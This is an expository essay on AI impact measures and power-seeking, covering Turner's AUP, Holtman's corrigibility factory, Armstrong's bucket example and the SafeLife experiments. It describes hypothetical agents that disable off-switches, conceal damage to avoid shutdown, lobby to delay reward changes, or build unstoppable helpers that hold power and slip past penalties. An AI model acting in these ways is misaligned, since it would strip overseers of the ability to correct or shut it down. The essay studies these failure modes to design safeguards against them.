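In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports the concern. He distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps with most of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI agents will lack such restraints. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't show this, and power in the theorem's sense is just as useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving whales.

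Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that disempowering humanity may not keep the agent's options open. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity could remove some options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. In the candy example, four of the six orders favour waiting, but an agent that likes candy best will eat the candy. The other orders matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone could list robbery, blackmail and murder as further options, and most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime. Lengthening the list doesn't make him more likely to have criminal values. Designers also don't choose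 rewards by shuffling them.

Turner argued on AXRP that very few objectives avoid catastrophe when an agent maximises them competently, so designers would have trouble specifying one. Thorstad replies that a capable system needs only imperfect moral learning to recognise that disempowering humanity would be wrong. As evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. But Thorstad is right that the theorem gives no probability for any particular trained system, because it contains no model of training.

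These objections weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe more than they weaken the case for a penalty, since people insure against events they consider unlikely. Thorstad's objection about "Dreamland" is a bigger problem for the penalty because it concerns how the measure counts.

Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is something harmless, such as counting a different number of sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad uses this case to pose a dilemma for Turner. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then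 the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and being only one state does not make shutdown unattractive.

A similar problem affects a power penalty with random goals. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent random rewards between 0 and 1, a patient agent inside it can expect a best reward of 0.99 per step, compared with 0.5 in a single shutdown state. By this measure, the agent has nearly twice as much power counting sheep as it has when shut down, although it can't affect anyone in either case. To avoid this, someone has to specify that the 99 states are practically equivalent. Goals in the same format as the task reward would probably not depend on the sheep, but then the equivalence comes from the choice of format.

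Filan found a similar oddity in Pac-Man, one of Turner's own examples. If the final screen shows the player's score, the game has several possible final screens, and a far-sighted agent tends to stay alive to choose among them, but this tendency may disappear if every game ends with the same blank screen. Turner agreed that agents concerned only with long-run averages are a bad model in that case, and suggested using agents that discount the future slightly. The example still shows that a measure of power that makes no reference to human values can depend on a detail of how someone describes the world.

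### Turner's later doubts

By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had become less hopeful about using impact measures to restrain very advanced systems. If designers could adjust how much impact an agent was allowed, competing firms would each have a reason to allow a little more, and he expected someone to allow too much. An impact measure also doesn't ensure that training produces an agent that pursues the stated objective at all. He was leaning towards thinking that there is no clean way to stop an agent from seeking power while it maximises a utility function.

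He also said that the paper containing the theorem shouldn't, on its own, change anyone's view of real-world risk very much, because it deals with optimal policies and fully observable environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered a range of decision procedures, including random choice and learning from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that a change of settings can direct them towards different outcomes. They argue that such procedures also tend to produce power-seeking.

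In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought the paper gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that the agent tries to obtain reward, whereas a trained system may come to pursue something else. On this view, the theorem is much less relevant to trained systems, but the note doesn't address whether random goals can be used to detect a gain in power.

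### The off-switch tests

The most direct test of a power penalty is whether the agent lets people switch it off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a test world called Survival Incentive, in which the agent shuts down unless it disables a switch within two turns. Turner predicted that relative reachability would pass his other six tests but fail this one, because an agent that has shut down can no longer reach any state it could reach before.

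The off-switch experiments described earlier support this view in the case of penalties that count only losses. With the inaction baseline and either of the two measures, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all changes did not. Turner said on AXRP that an AUP agent let itself be shut down at many penalty levels, but would have avoided shutdown with only the task reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that AUP matched or outperformed relative reachability on its benchmark tasks.

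A penalty on all changes also affects an agent that is unsure whether its operators will switch it off. Suppose it has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 while it is running and 0 once it is off. If the operators are equally likely to leave the agent on or switch it off, doing nothing has a total expected value of 1.5. The total rises by 1.5 if the agent disables the switch and falls by 1.5 if it switches itself off. AUP penalises both actions, which gives the agent a reason to leave the decision to the operators.

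The penalty can also adapt if the agent's expectations are wrong. In one of Turner's examples, an agent thinks shutdown is unlikely and stays where it is, then sees a person getting the off-switch ready. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the current situation. Doing nothing would now lead to shutdown, so resisting it would incur the full penalty.

The same arithmetic can favour concealment. Suppose the agent has broken something, nobody has noticed, and it expects to stay on. Telling the operators would raise the chance of shutdown from zero to one half and lower the expected total from 3 to 1.5, so a penalty on all changes would discourage the agent from telling them. Turner saw a benefit in the agent's reluctance to change its chances of shutdown, because it would avoid acts that people might disapprove of. But he added that it might still do small harmful things if it was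 practically sure nobody would find out, and he listed concealment among the ways an agent could game the penalty. On AXRP, he said that AUP does little to prevent manipulation except where manipulation is a means to power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible (willing to accept correction).

The tests therefore support only the narrow claim that an agent that can foresee its shutdown will accept it if the penalty counts gains and is large enough. They don't show that the agent will help people to decide whether to shut it down. Even the narrow result did not hold when Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of the test in which the episode continues after the interruption.

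### An agent that foresees everything

In later essays, Turner considered penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. The agent could keep making widgets, but it would be penalised for greatly increasing its capacity to make them. This would be simpler than choosing auxiliary goals. But those essays also define impact as a change in how much someone expects to be able to achieve, and a perfect planner in a predictable world never has to revise that expectation.

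Suppose an agent plans to take over a second factory on its third step. From the start, it expects to make 1,000 widgets in total, including those from the second factory. After the third step, it still expects to make 1,000, so the takeover has had no impact by this definition.

Turner replied that he meant power as people ordinarily perceive it, which depends on the opportunities that someone of roughly human ability could notice and use. A person who gains a fortune gains power in this sense, even if a perfect planner had predicted it. His critic answered that an instruction such as "be nice" would also solve a great deal if designers could rely on the agent to understand it as people do. Power may be easier than niceness to define without mentioning people, but a formal definition based on changed expectations brings back the original difficulty.

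Auxiliary goals partly avoid this problem. The agent isn't following the best policy for any of them, so its prospects of achieving them do change as it pursues its main goal. The critic liked AUP mainly for this reason, and thought that a version without auxiliary goals would lose most of the benefit.

The escape is incomplete. Suppose every auxiliary goal is worth 100 if the agent controls a factory and nothing otherwise, and the factory will remain available. The illustrative figures below show what a perfectly informed agent gains when it takes the factory, with γ = 0.99.

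| Steps needed to take control | Value before starting | Value once in control | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 100 | 63.4 |

If the agent can take the factory in its next step, the goals are already worth 99 before it acts. A penalty based on correct forecasts therefore mostly reflects the time the agent saves by taking it. A slow rise to power incurs a large total penalty, but a quick seizure incurs almost none. This changes when doing nothing would destroy the opportunity, as in the off-switch test, where an idle agent loses everything.

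Real agents don't have perfect foresight, as both Turner and his critic acknowledged. An agent that has never learned how a factory would help with its auxiliary goals will register a large gain once it has one and learns how useful it is. But the penalty then depends partly on the agent's ignorance, and more capable agents will be less ignorant.

### A helper that holds the power

In Armstrong's example, the robot heading for the blue button reduced its penalty by restricting its own movements. He also argued that an agent could build a helper to hold power on its behalf. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it does not necessarily count another machine's power.

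Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, each with an attainable value of 0.8 if it does nothing. It builds a second machine to pursue its main task. If the machine obeyed orders, the agent could tell it to pursue either auxiliary goal, and both attainable values might rise to 1. The total change under AUP would then be 0.4. The agent therefore builds a machine that ignores its orders and keeps each attainable value at 0.8, so the measured change is 0, apart from any change caused by building it. The machine can then take over the factory, which affects everyone else just as it would if the agent had done it.

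The stepwise baseline makes this easier. Once the machine exists, it keeps working whether or not the agent acts, so its later actions are part of the default. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world without the machine, but it too counts only what the original agent could achieve.

The obvious remedy is to count the helper's power as the agent's own. This requires a way to recognise which things are agents and which of those work for the original one. For example, a contractor hired by a robot may count as a helper, but a thermostat it builds does not. These distinctions don't depend on what people prefer, but they do require information about what the things in the world are. Such information is part of what Armstrong meant by semantic structure, which Turner had hoped to solve the power problem without.

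*Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests a check that might help, called intent verification. It penalises actions that don't advance the agent's main goal, because an agent without a penalty would have no reason to take them. An agent that limited its own movements would fail the check. Building a helper to do the task would pass, though an ordinary maximiser would have no reason to make the helper keep its maker's options constant. Whether the check catches this feature of the helper depends on how finely it divides actions. If it counts "build a helper" as one action, it would miss the feature.

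Measuring the agent's ability to achieve its main goal would also detect the helper, since a machine devoted to that goal makes it much easier to achieve. But this version of the penalty fails if the agent has perfect foresight, because an agent that planned to build the helper has already included it in its forecast. Penalties based on auxiliary goals are less vulnerable to foresight but worse at detecting helpers.

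Turner's critic concluded that AUP is a good stand-in for power except in very strange circumstances or when an agent is looking for loopholes, and that it is useful but not safe for a superintelligence. That seems fair as a judgement of the experiments with small agents. It is less encouraging for Turner's order of priorities, because he put power first out of concern about superhuman agents, which would be the best at finding loopholes.

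## The view that human values and other people must be represented explicitly

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket in front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts. The quickest way across is to run, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they only want roughly the same amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. Restoring the balance of salts would take a lot of work, and restoring the same molecules is impossible. Armstrong suggests that the bucket might contain ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath someone's husband took before he died. A refill would fully replace ordinary water, but it would be worthless to the widow.

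The robot can't avoid the problem by leaving every bucket alone. Nearly every action is irreversible in some respect, so a robot that avoided anything that might be a serious loss by some standard would do nothing. Sometimes it ought to kick the bucket, for example to reach a fire at the other end of the pool. Armstrong concluded that a measure of low impact must include some human preferences, because nothing else determines whether kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required.

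### What the cost of a replacement can capture

Michael Cohen, commenting on Armstrong's post, argued that AUP might get many such cases right without any information about preferences. Most goals don't depend on particular molecules, so if a goal requires what is in the bucket, an agent that kicks it over loses roughly the effort of making a replacement. The penalty should therefore be higher for a mixture that is hard to recreate, and higher again if many goals require it.

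Suppose, for example, that two auxiliary goals need the bucket's contents, each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it at once, and γ = 0.99. If a refill takes one step, each goal loses 0.01, for a total of 0.02. If the agent has to spend 50 steps mixing salts, each loses 0.39, for a total of 0.79. Losing the industrial mixture therefore counts about forty times as much as losing ordinary water, although nobody has told the agent about the industrial process. But refilling the bathwater also takes one step, so losing it counts for 0.02, the same as losing ordinary water.

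The same problem arises with people. If the auxiliary goals concern delivering parcels, a courier's death delays the agent only until it finds another courier, even though his family can't replace him.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, proposed looking at physical consequences. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, spilling it matters because of the explosion. Armstrong thought this relied on something like entropy, and replied that such a measure doesn't match people's ideas of what is similar enough. Someone who needs any liquid would accept purple alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no change to it. Hobson answered that his proposal looked only at future consequences, and then suggested a simpler rule against predictably affecting large amounts of energy. Under this rule, the robot could shuffle a pack of cards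 but couldn't tip out the reactor's water. The rule could plausibly catch explosions and hurricanes, but it doesn't account for harms like the widow's grief.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Krakovna described a dilemma in choosing AUP's auxiliary goals. If the designer uses human preferences to choose them, the measure is no longer value-agnostic, and Krakovna would expect Armstrong to have no objection to it. Otherwise, the penalty may be the same for a treasured bucket as for a worthless one.

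Turner argued that AUP does not depend on choosing the right description of the world. Krakovna answered that this is true only among descriptions that preserve every difference relevant to what people really want. A designer with no information about preferences can't know whether a description meets this condition. For example, a description that includes the volume and saltiness of water but not where it came from can't distinguish bathwater from other water with the same volume and saltiness, even if people care about the difference.

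### Correction after the loss

Turner agreed that it is very hard to work out from the state of the world what a minimal impact on people would be, but said that AUP was never meant to do this. He expected the robot to walk round the bucket anyway, because kicking it would disturb most of the attainable values. More importantly, if an agent has not taken power from people, they can still get it to do what they want. On this view, the widow's loss is not the kind of catastrophe that AUP is meant to prevent.

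This is a reasonable defence if the robot will meet many buckets. After the first accident, its owner can tell it to leave them alone, and an agent without excessive power can't stop the owner from changing its instructions. But the correction would not restore the lost bathwater or bring a pedestrian back to life. Turner's reply is a good reason to protect people's ability to correct an agent before anything else, but it doesn't explain how the agent should choose between a human, P pigeons and C cats the first time.

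Turner called Krakovna's summary cogent and attributed the remaining difference to a deeper disagreement about what researchers need an impact measure to do. Krakovna told Armstrong that a low weight on the whole penalty would let the robot kick the bucket to reach the fire, while weights on particular states or goals could protect bathwater that people value. She added that the measure could use preferences as long as it needed less information about them than learning human values in general would. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed. He thought that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree about what has a low impact.

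### Holtman's factory

Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, came to penalties on lost options while working on a different problem. He wanted people to be able to change an agent's goal after switching it on, without giving the agent a reason to resist or manipulate the change.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* describes an agent running a factory that can build ten cars per time step. At first, the agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Just after its sixth action, people change the reward for a petrol car to −2, unless the agent has lobbied them to wait. An ordinary agent foresees the change and lobbies, because each step of delay lets it build more petrol cars at the original reward.

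Holtman removes this incentive with a balancing term. When the reward function changes, the agent receives a one-off payment of

V_old(x) − V_new(x)

Here x is the state of the world, V_old is the most total reward the agent could have received from that state under the old reward function, and V_new is the most it can receive under the new one. The added reward makes up the difference exactly, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the change, but it also gains nothing by preparing for it. It plans as though its present reward function will last forever, even if it can predict that people are about to replace that function. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps granting subsidies for solar panels until the day a new policy takes effect, although the staff know that the policy is coming.

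This is why the agent skips the maintenance that its equipment for electric cars needs. Holtman simulated three agents in this situation.

| Agent | Before people change the reward | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing term | two steps of petrol cars, maintenance, two of petrol cars, one of petrol cars with lobbying, one more of petrol cars | builds electric cars |
| Balancing term | six steps of petrol cars | builds electric cars for three steps, then the equipment breaks and it does nothing |
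| Balancing term and penalty | two steps of petrol cars, maintenance, three of petrol cars | builds electric cars |

The agent without the balancing term looks after its equipment because it expects to need it, but it also delays the people's decision by a step. The penalty gives the third agent the same care for its equipment without the lobbying. Its reward function is

R(x, x′) = R_petrol(x, x′) − 10,000 if V_electric(x) < 5

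where x′ is the next state and V_electric(x) is the highest discounted total that an agent rewarded for electric cars could earn from state x. If V_electric is 5 or more, the penalty is zero. One step of full production earns 10, so the penalty applies only when the ability to build electric cars has almost disappeared. Maintenance costs one step of petrol cars, worth 20, which is very little compared with 10,000.

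The formula resembles attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, except that it has no baseline. A penalty based on comparison with inaction would not discourage the agent from skipping maintenance, because the equipment would also break if the agent did nothing. AUP could even discourage maintenance. In a factory that runs for 25 steps, ignoring discounting, an agent that does the maintenance at step 3 could earn 220 from electric cars afterwards, while an agent that does nothing at step 3 could earn only 60 before the equipment breaks. AUP would penalise the agent for this difference of 160. Holtman's version makes the agent responsible for keeping an ability above a fixed level, whatever threatens it.

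### A chosen set of goals

A penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars won't preserve the ability to make paperclips. Holtman therefore gives a more general form:

R(x, x′) = R_petrol(x, x′) + Σ C_i( V_i(x) )

Each V_i is the most reward the agent could get under one of a chosen set of reward functions, and C_i converts that value into a penalty. The set might cover many products, or activities unrelated to running a factory. A designer could give each ability its own minimum level and its own penalty, such as 10,000 for losing the ability to make electric cars and 500 for losing the ability to make paperclips.

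People can also recalibrate these penalties, which are part of the reward function they can replace, and the balancing term removes the agent's direct gain from changing when that replacement happens. If the agent spends too much on maintenance, people can lower a penalty, and if they think of another ability worth keeping, they can add a penalty for losing it. The designers therefore don't have to get every number right before they switch the agent on, which answers part of the earlier worry about setting the scale factor. But they still have to notice a mistake before the agent destroys something they can't replace.

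Even in this general form, the penalty is meant to keep the agent's own sensors and actuators (the equipment it acts with) flexible, not necessarily to protect its wider environment. Holtman's success in the factory is therefore no evidence that such a penalty could let an agent weigh human lives against pigeons. That success also depended on agents that knew from the start exactly how their world worked.

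*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) presents an earlier form of the penalty as a sixth requirement, added to a list of five, for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it will need to behave as people want after they press the button. This form of the penalty also affects which machines the agent builds.

Suppose the agent can build a second assembly line for petrol cars, and a line that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it. With only a balancing term, the agent has no preference between them. With the penalty, it avoids the unstoppable line. After the reward changes, the main line could earn 10 per step from electric cars, but the unstoppable line would lose 20 per step on petrol cars. The attainable total would be well below 5, so the penalty would apply.

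The protection disappears if the second line makes only petrol engines. The new reward function subtracts points for finished petrol cars but has no penalty for engines, so the agent has no reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman expects an agent in an uncertain world to prefer helpers it can stop or redirect, because its own plans may change. A designer who wants a firmer guarantee has to define what counts as a helper and what it means to stop one, which Holtman describes as a hard problem.

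Very large penalties can also be dangerous. Holtman tested another penalty of 10,000, which applied if the agent allowed something to alter its reward function. He warns that too large a penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites. It could also make the agent easy to blackmail. If an attacker threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars, worth 4, the agent should comply whenever it thinks the threat has more than a 0.04% chance of being real. A designer who weighted human lives heavily enough to outweigh any number of pigeons would have to consider similar threats.

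### Why Holtman wanted at least two players

Holtman accepted Turner's mathematical argument that many agents have an incentive to seek power. But in the 2020 exchange, he said that such incentives become catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seeking parties meet and their goals don't fully agree, so he wanted models with more than one player.

Suppose that in the factory example, each act of lobbying postpones the people's decision by two steps. An agent without the balancing term can then lobby at every other step and prevent the change for the whole life of the factory. It makes one fewer petrol car each time it lobbies. Its equipment stays intact and it could still build electric cars, so a penalty for losing that ability would not apply. But the people have lost control over what the factory makes, and a model that doesn't include people cannot represent that loss.

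Giving the people another possible action can also expose faults in a safety measure. In a second version of the factory, people attack the equipment that makes petrol cars if they find that the agent is still building them after the change. This normally takes three steps, but the agent can delay it by lobbying. The balanced agent never lobbied in the first version, but in the second it did so when each act of lobbying could postpone a decision by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step.

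The balancing term causes this problem. It gives the agent the reward it would have received by ignoring the change, but an agent that ignored the change would now lose its petrol equipment in an attack. Delaying the change also delays this hypothetical attack, so the agent gains by lobbying after all. Holtman attributes the fault to the move from a single decision by the people to a longer interaction between them and the agent. The fault is the best evidence for his view about players, because the agent had looked completely safe in the simpler model.

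Turner thought the agent shouldn't need to track anyone else's power. He said the simplest workable design would just prevent the AI from gaining much power for itself, though he was also studying power-seeking among several players. Holtman replied that he was more concerned with what researchers needed in order to understand the problem than with how rich a model the AI needed.

Holtman gave an example from his own proofs. One of his safety properties requires the agent to be indifferent to who or what controls the terminal through which people change its reward. He defines this mathematically by comparing two versions of the world that differ only in how that control works, and requiring the agent to act identically in both. The agent's reward function does not contain this comparison. Similarly, a researcher studying power may need to measure how it is divided between the players, even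 if none of the players uses that measure.

This makes the two positions easier to combine than they first appear. An AI could follow Turner's simple rule about its own power while researchers test the rule in a model that includes people. But Holtman's lobbying example suggests the test is necessary, because a loss of control that leaves all the machinery intact is easy to overlook.

### The reward function or the learning algorithm

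Turner had mentioned a paper that modified a particular deep Q-learning algorithm to make an agent take other agents' power into account. Holtman preferred to add information about people by extending the reward function wherever possible, because a reward function can be given to many different learning systems, including future ones. A change to one learning algorithm may be useless once researchers replace that algorithm.

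Holtman's safety layer can be wrapped around any learning system that predicts what will happen next and finishes its calculations in a finite time. From the moment it is switched on, the agent is indifferent to control of the terminal, because this indifference is a property only of its internal calculations. Holtman doubted that the same could be guaranteed for a Q-learning agent that starts from a table of random values.

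There is no such guarantee for side effects. A designer can make the reward function subtract points if a sensor detects a broken vase. In principle, a video system could also detect a robot holding back a person who is walking towards the terminal. But a newly started agent doesn't fully know what its actions will do, so it may break the vase while learning. Some things people care about are also hard to detect. Holtman says that nobody can build an unambiguous sensor for unwanted manipulation, which is one reason he used a balancing term to remove the motive for it.

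In his paper, he also imagines people giving the agent spoken corrections, such as "Never again take a shortcut by driving over the cat." Such a correction adds an explicit moral distinction to the reward function with very little effort from the owner. But the system that interprets the sentence has to recognise a cat and what counts as driving over one. Much of the structure has therefore moved into whatever system learned to understand speech and recognise animals.

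A more serious difficulty arises if training produces an agent that doesn't pursue the reward function exactly. In an earlier discussion of his work, Holtman accepted that training might lose some of a carefully designed property. He would rather add the safety layer directly to the finished agent, but he didn't know whether or how this could be done for a neural network. His preference for the reward function is convincing for agents that explicitly plan to maximise it, but much less so for trained networks, where a designer may have to check what the agent has learned as well as what the reward function contains.

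### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah made a more general argument against impact measures that don't represent human values. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic outcome) and useful (able to let the AI do valuable work). Impact measures are meant to be objective and safe, so Shah expects them to lose much of their usefulness.

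In the bucket example, a robot that never kicks any bucket protects the bathwater but lets the fire burn. One that kicks any bucket it can quickly refill reaches the fire, but it also spills the bathwater when there is no fire. To behave well in both situations, the robot needs to know that the bathwater matters to the widow and that the fire matters more.

The conflict is sharper for catastrophes because the most valuable work often changes a great deal. An AI that developed a vaccine would alter the futures of millions of people, and so would one that developed a plague. A measure that limits the amount of change regardless of its value would have to forbid both, unless it also relied on some other difference between them. Turner would distinguish them by whether the AI gains power, which might separate some plagues from some vaccines, but a company that owned the only vaccine would also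 gain a great deal of power.

Shah's argument is an unproven expectation, and small experiments can't settle it, because in a gridworld an agent can do everything its designer asked while leaving the boxes movable. Turner thought that Shah had chosen roughly the right requirements, and Turner's own list of objections, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, includes the possibility that low-impact agents will be much harder to use productively. He also noted that developers under competitive pressure have an incentive to drop safety measures that take time or computing power. They would have another reason to drop a penalty if it made the agent less useful.

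### Where the exchange ended

Holtman first described his intuitions as in complete disagreement with Krakovna's and Turner's. After they replied, none of the three defended the claim that a designer could reproduce human judgements about people, pigeons and cats just by tuning constants in a measure without preferences. Holtman agreed with Turner that stopping an AI from seeking catastrophic power should need less semantic structure.

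Turner and Holtman still disagreed about how much less was needed. Turner hoped to need none, whereas Holtman thought that even a proper analysis of the problem had to include other players. The remaining difference with Krakovna was partly about what counts as semantic structure.

Safety measures designed for one toy world often use quantities that make sense only there, such as how equally the players share a supply of batteries. Holtman thought turning them into measures that apply to every world, toy or real, was an important challenge, but he complained that he rarely saw researchers attempt it. He wrote that the mathematics was difficult but did not think this was the whole explanation, which was partly why he had been asking people about semantic structure.

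## What agents trained without a model of their environment have achieved

Most of the agents described so far acted in very small environments, and a simulator often supplied part of their penalty. A household robot has no perfect simulator of the house. Whether a penalty on lost options can work for such a robot depends partly on how much of the penalty it can learn from experience, without learning to predict the effects of its actions.

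### The parts that experience can supply

Agents can learn the values that a penalty compares from experience, as those of Krakovna and colleagues did. Relative reachability is difficult to scale because its table would need a billion billion entries in a world with a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest computing it over a set of representative states instead.

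The baseline is harder to learn because no agent can observe a world in which it never acted. If every episode starts the same way and nothing happens by chance, the agent can stay idle for one episode and record what happens. Otherwise, two episodes will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent, and only a simulator can show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had stayed idle. Krakovna and colleagues used their perfect simulator even for the stepwise baseline.

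AUP can work without the simulator because it compares the Q-values of two actions in the same state. Whenever the agent does nothing for a step, it updates the no-op's Q-value for each auxiliary goal, as it would for any other action. After enough practice, the agent can look up both values without predicting what either action would do.

These Q-values also capture some delayed harm. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which a vase is whole, and γ is 0.99. Holding on to the vase then has a Q-value of 100. If the robot lets go and cannot catch the vase, which stays whole for two more steps, letting go has a Q-value of 1.99. The penalty therefore counts a loss of about 98 before the vase breaks.

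But a Q-value measures how well the agent could do at the auxiliary goal if it acted optimally from then on. A robot that opens the front door and exposes a vase to the wind could still go back and close the door, so the Q-value hardly falls. An inaction rollout would reveal the loss, but it needs at least a partial model. An agent could in principle learn the same quantity without a model by opening doors, standing still and seeing what breaks, but some vases would break while it learned.

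### Penalties on distance

*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proposes "distance-impact penalties", which work directly with model-free algorithms and use a measure of the distance between states. Its main theorem is that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

An agent can be penalised for lasting changes without having to forecast them, because the penalty can be calculated by comparing states it has already visited. In one simple scheme, the agent loses reward equal to any increase in its distance from the starting state at each step, and regains reward equal to any decrease. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty equals the final distance, whatever happened in between. Suppose that moving a chair by one square adds 1 to the distance and breaking a vase adds 20. A robot that moves the chair three squares to get past, then puts it back, loses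 3 and regains 3. A robot that breaks the vase loses 20 and never regains it.

The paper also shows when a wrongly chosen penalty leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, and gives an upper bound on the error in other cases. In its gridworld tests, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks.

However, someone still has to choose the distances, even if the penalty is compatible with model-free learning. In Holtman's example of the human, the pigeons and the cats, they would have to specify how much larger the distance is when a human dies than when a pigeon does.

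### Before the agent has learned anything

An agent that learns its penalty from experience has no reliable penalty at the start. If every Q-value in AUP's tables is 0, the difference between the Q-values for breaking a vase and doing nothing is 0, so the agent isn't penalised for breaking the first vase. If the tables start with random numbers, the initial penalty is random too.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman doubted whether Q-learning agents that start from random values would have a different property, indifference to who controls the reward function. His alternative, an agent that learns the transition probabilities and plans with them, has that property from the start. This agent can still break the vase, even if it plans perfectly, if it wrongly predicts that the vase will bounce.

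One remedy, which Holtman describes as typical, is to train the agent in a simulation and then transfer what it has learned to a physical machine. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, doubt that this is enough. They argue that relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method all need a warm-up period to learn their values. Values learned in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, and nothing prevents damage during a warm-up in the real world.

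The objection is based on arguments, not experiments, and its strength depends on the machine. A warehouse robot can practise on cheap crates, and its owners can replace the few it breaks. Such practice offers much less protection when a system's first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

### A larger test world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP without a simulator in much larger worlds. They used SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019).

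SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, the number of living neighbours a cell has determines whether it comes to life, dies or stays as it is. Simple patterns can develop into complex and chaotic ones. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. No cell in the eight squares around the agent comes to life or dies on its own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern by walking up to it.

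A program generates the worlds at random, and they have billions of states. Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In three of them, the agent earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas. The easy version is static until the agent acts, a harder one has more green cells, and a third has "spawners" that produce yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

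The task rewards don't depend on the green cells, and disturbing them is the side effect the researchers measured. At the end of an episode, they compared the green cells with the arrangement that would have existed if the world had run undisturbed for the same time. The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, is the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements, roughly the least total movement that would turn one into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

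### One random goal

In the small gridworlds, an auxiliary goal could give every state its own random reward. An agent in a world with billions of states could never learn the value of such a goal, because it would hardly ever see the same state twice. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a goal that was arbitrary but had some pattern.

The agent's only auxiliary reward came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from that code. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of its world. The autoencoder then learned to compress each image into a single number, without anyone choosing what the number should measure, and this number served as the reward.

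The researchers then trained a second network for a million steps to learn Q-values for this auxiliary reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, they froze that network and trained the agent on its task reward minus the AUP penalty. They raised the scale factor β steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent penalised heavily before it has learned its task may learn to do nothing.

They compared this agent with four others:

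- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a model-free algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, trained with no penalty. The AUP agent used the same algorithm.
- DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, also with no penalty.
- A "naive" agent, which paid a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.
- A second AUP agent, whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a coarse image, with no autoencoder.

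The researchers tuned the settings only on the easy version of the cell-making task, then used them on all four tasks. This is fairer than the earlier Box test, which used the hidden performance score to help choose the scale factor separately for each world.

### Results on the four tasks

AUP had fewer side effects than PPO on every task, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive agent compared with AUP |
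|---|---|---|---|
| Make cells, easy | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Make cells, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Make cells, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

The task with spawners gives the best evidence for AUP. The naive agent was penalised for every yellow cell that appeared by chance, and it wandered erratically. AUP compares the agent's action with inaction from the present state, so it doesn't penalise the agent for cells the spawners produce. The AUP agent also finished its episodes in two thirds of the time PPO took.

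The naive penalty has an unfair advantage in the three static tasks. Only the agent changes anything in them, so the difference from the starting state closely tracks the hidden score. AUP's weak result on removing cells is still disappointing, because using AUP there would have prevented only a quarter of the damage.

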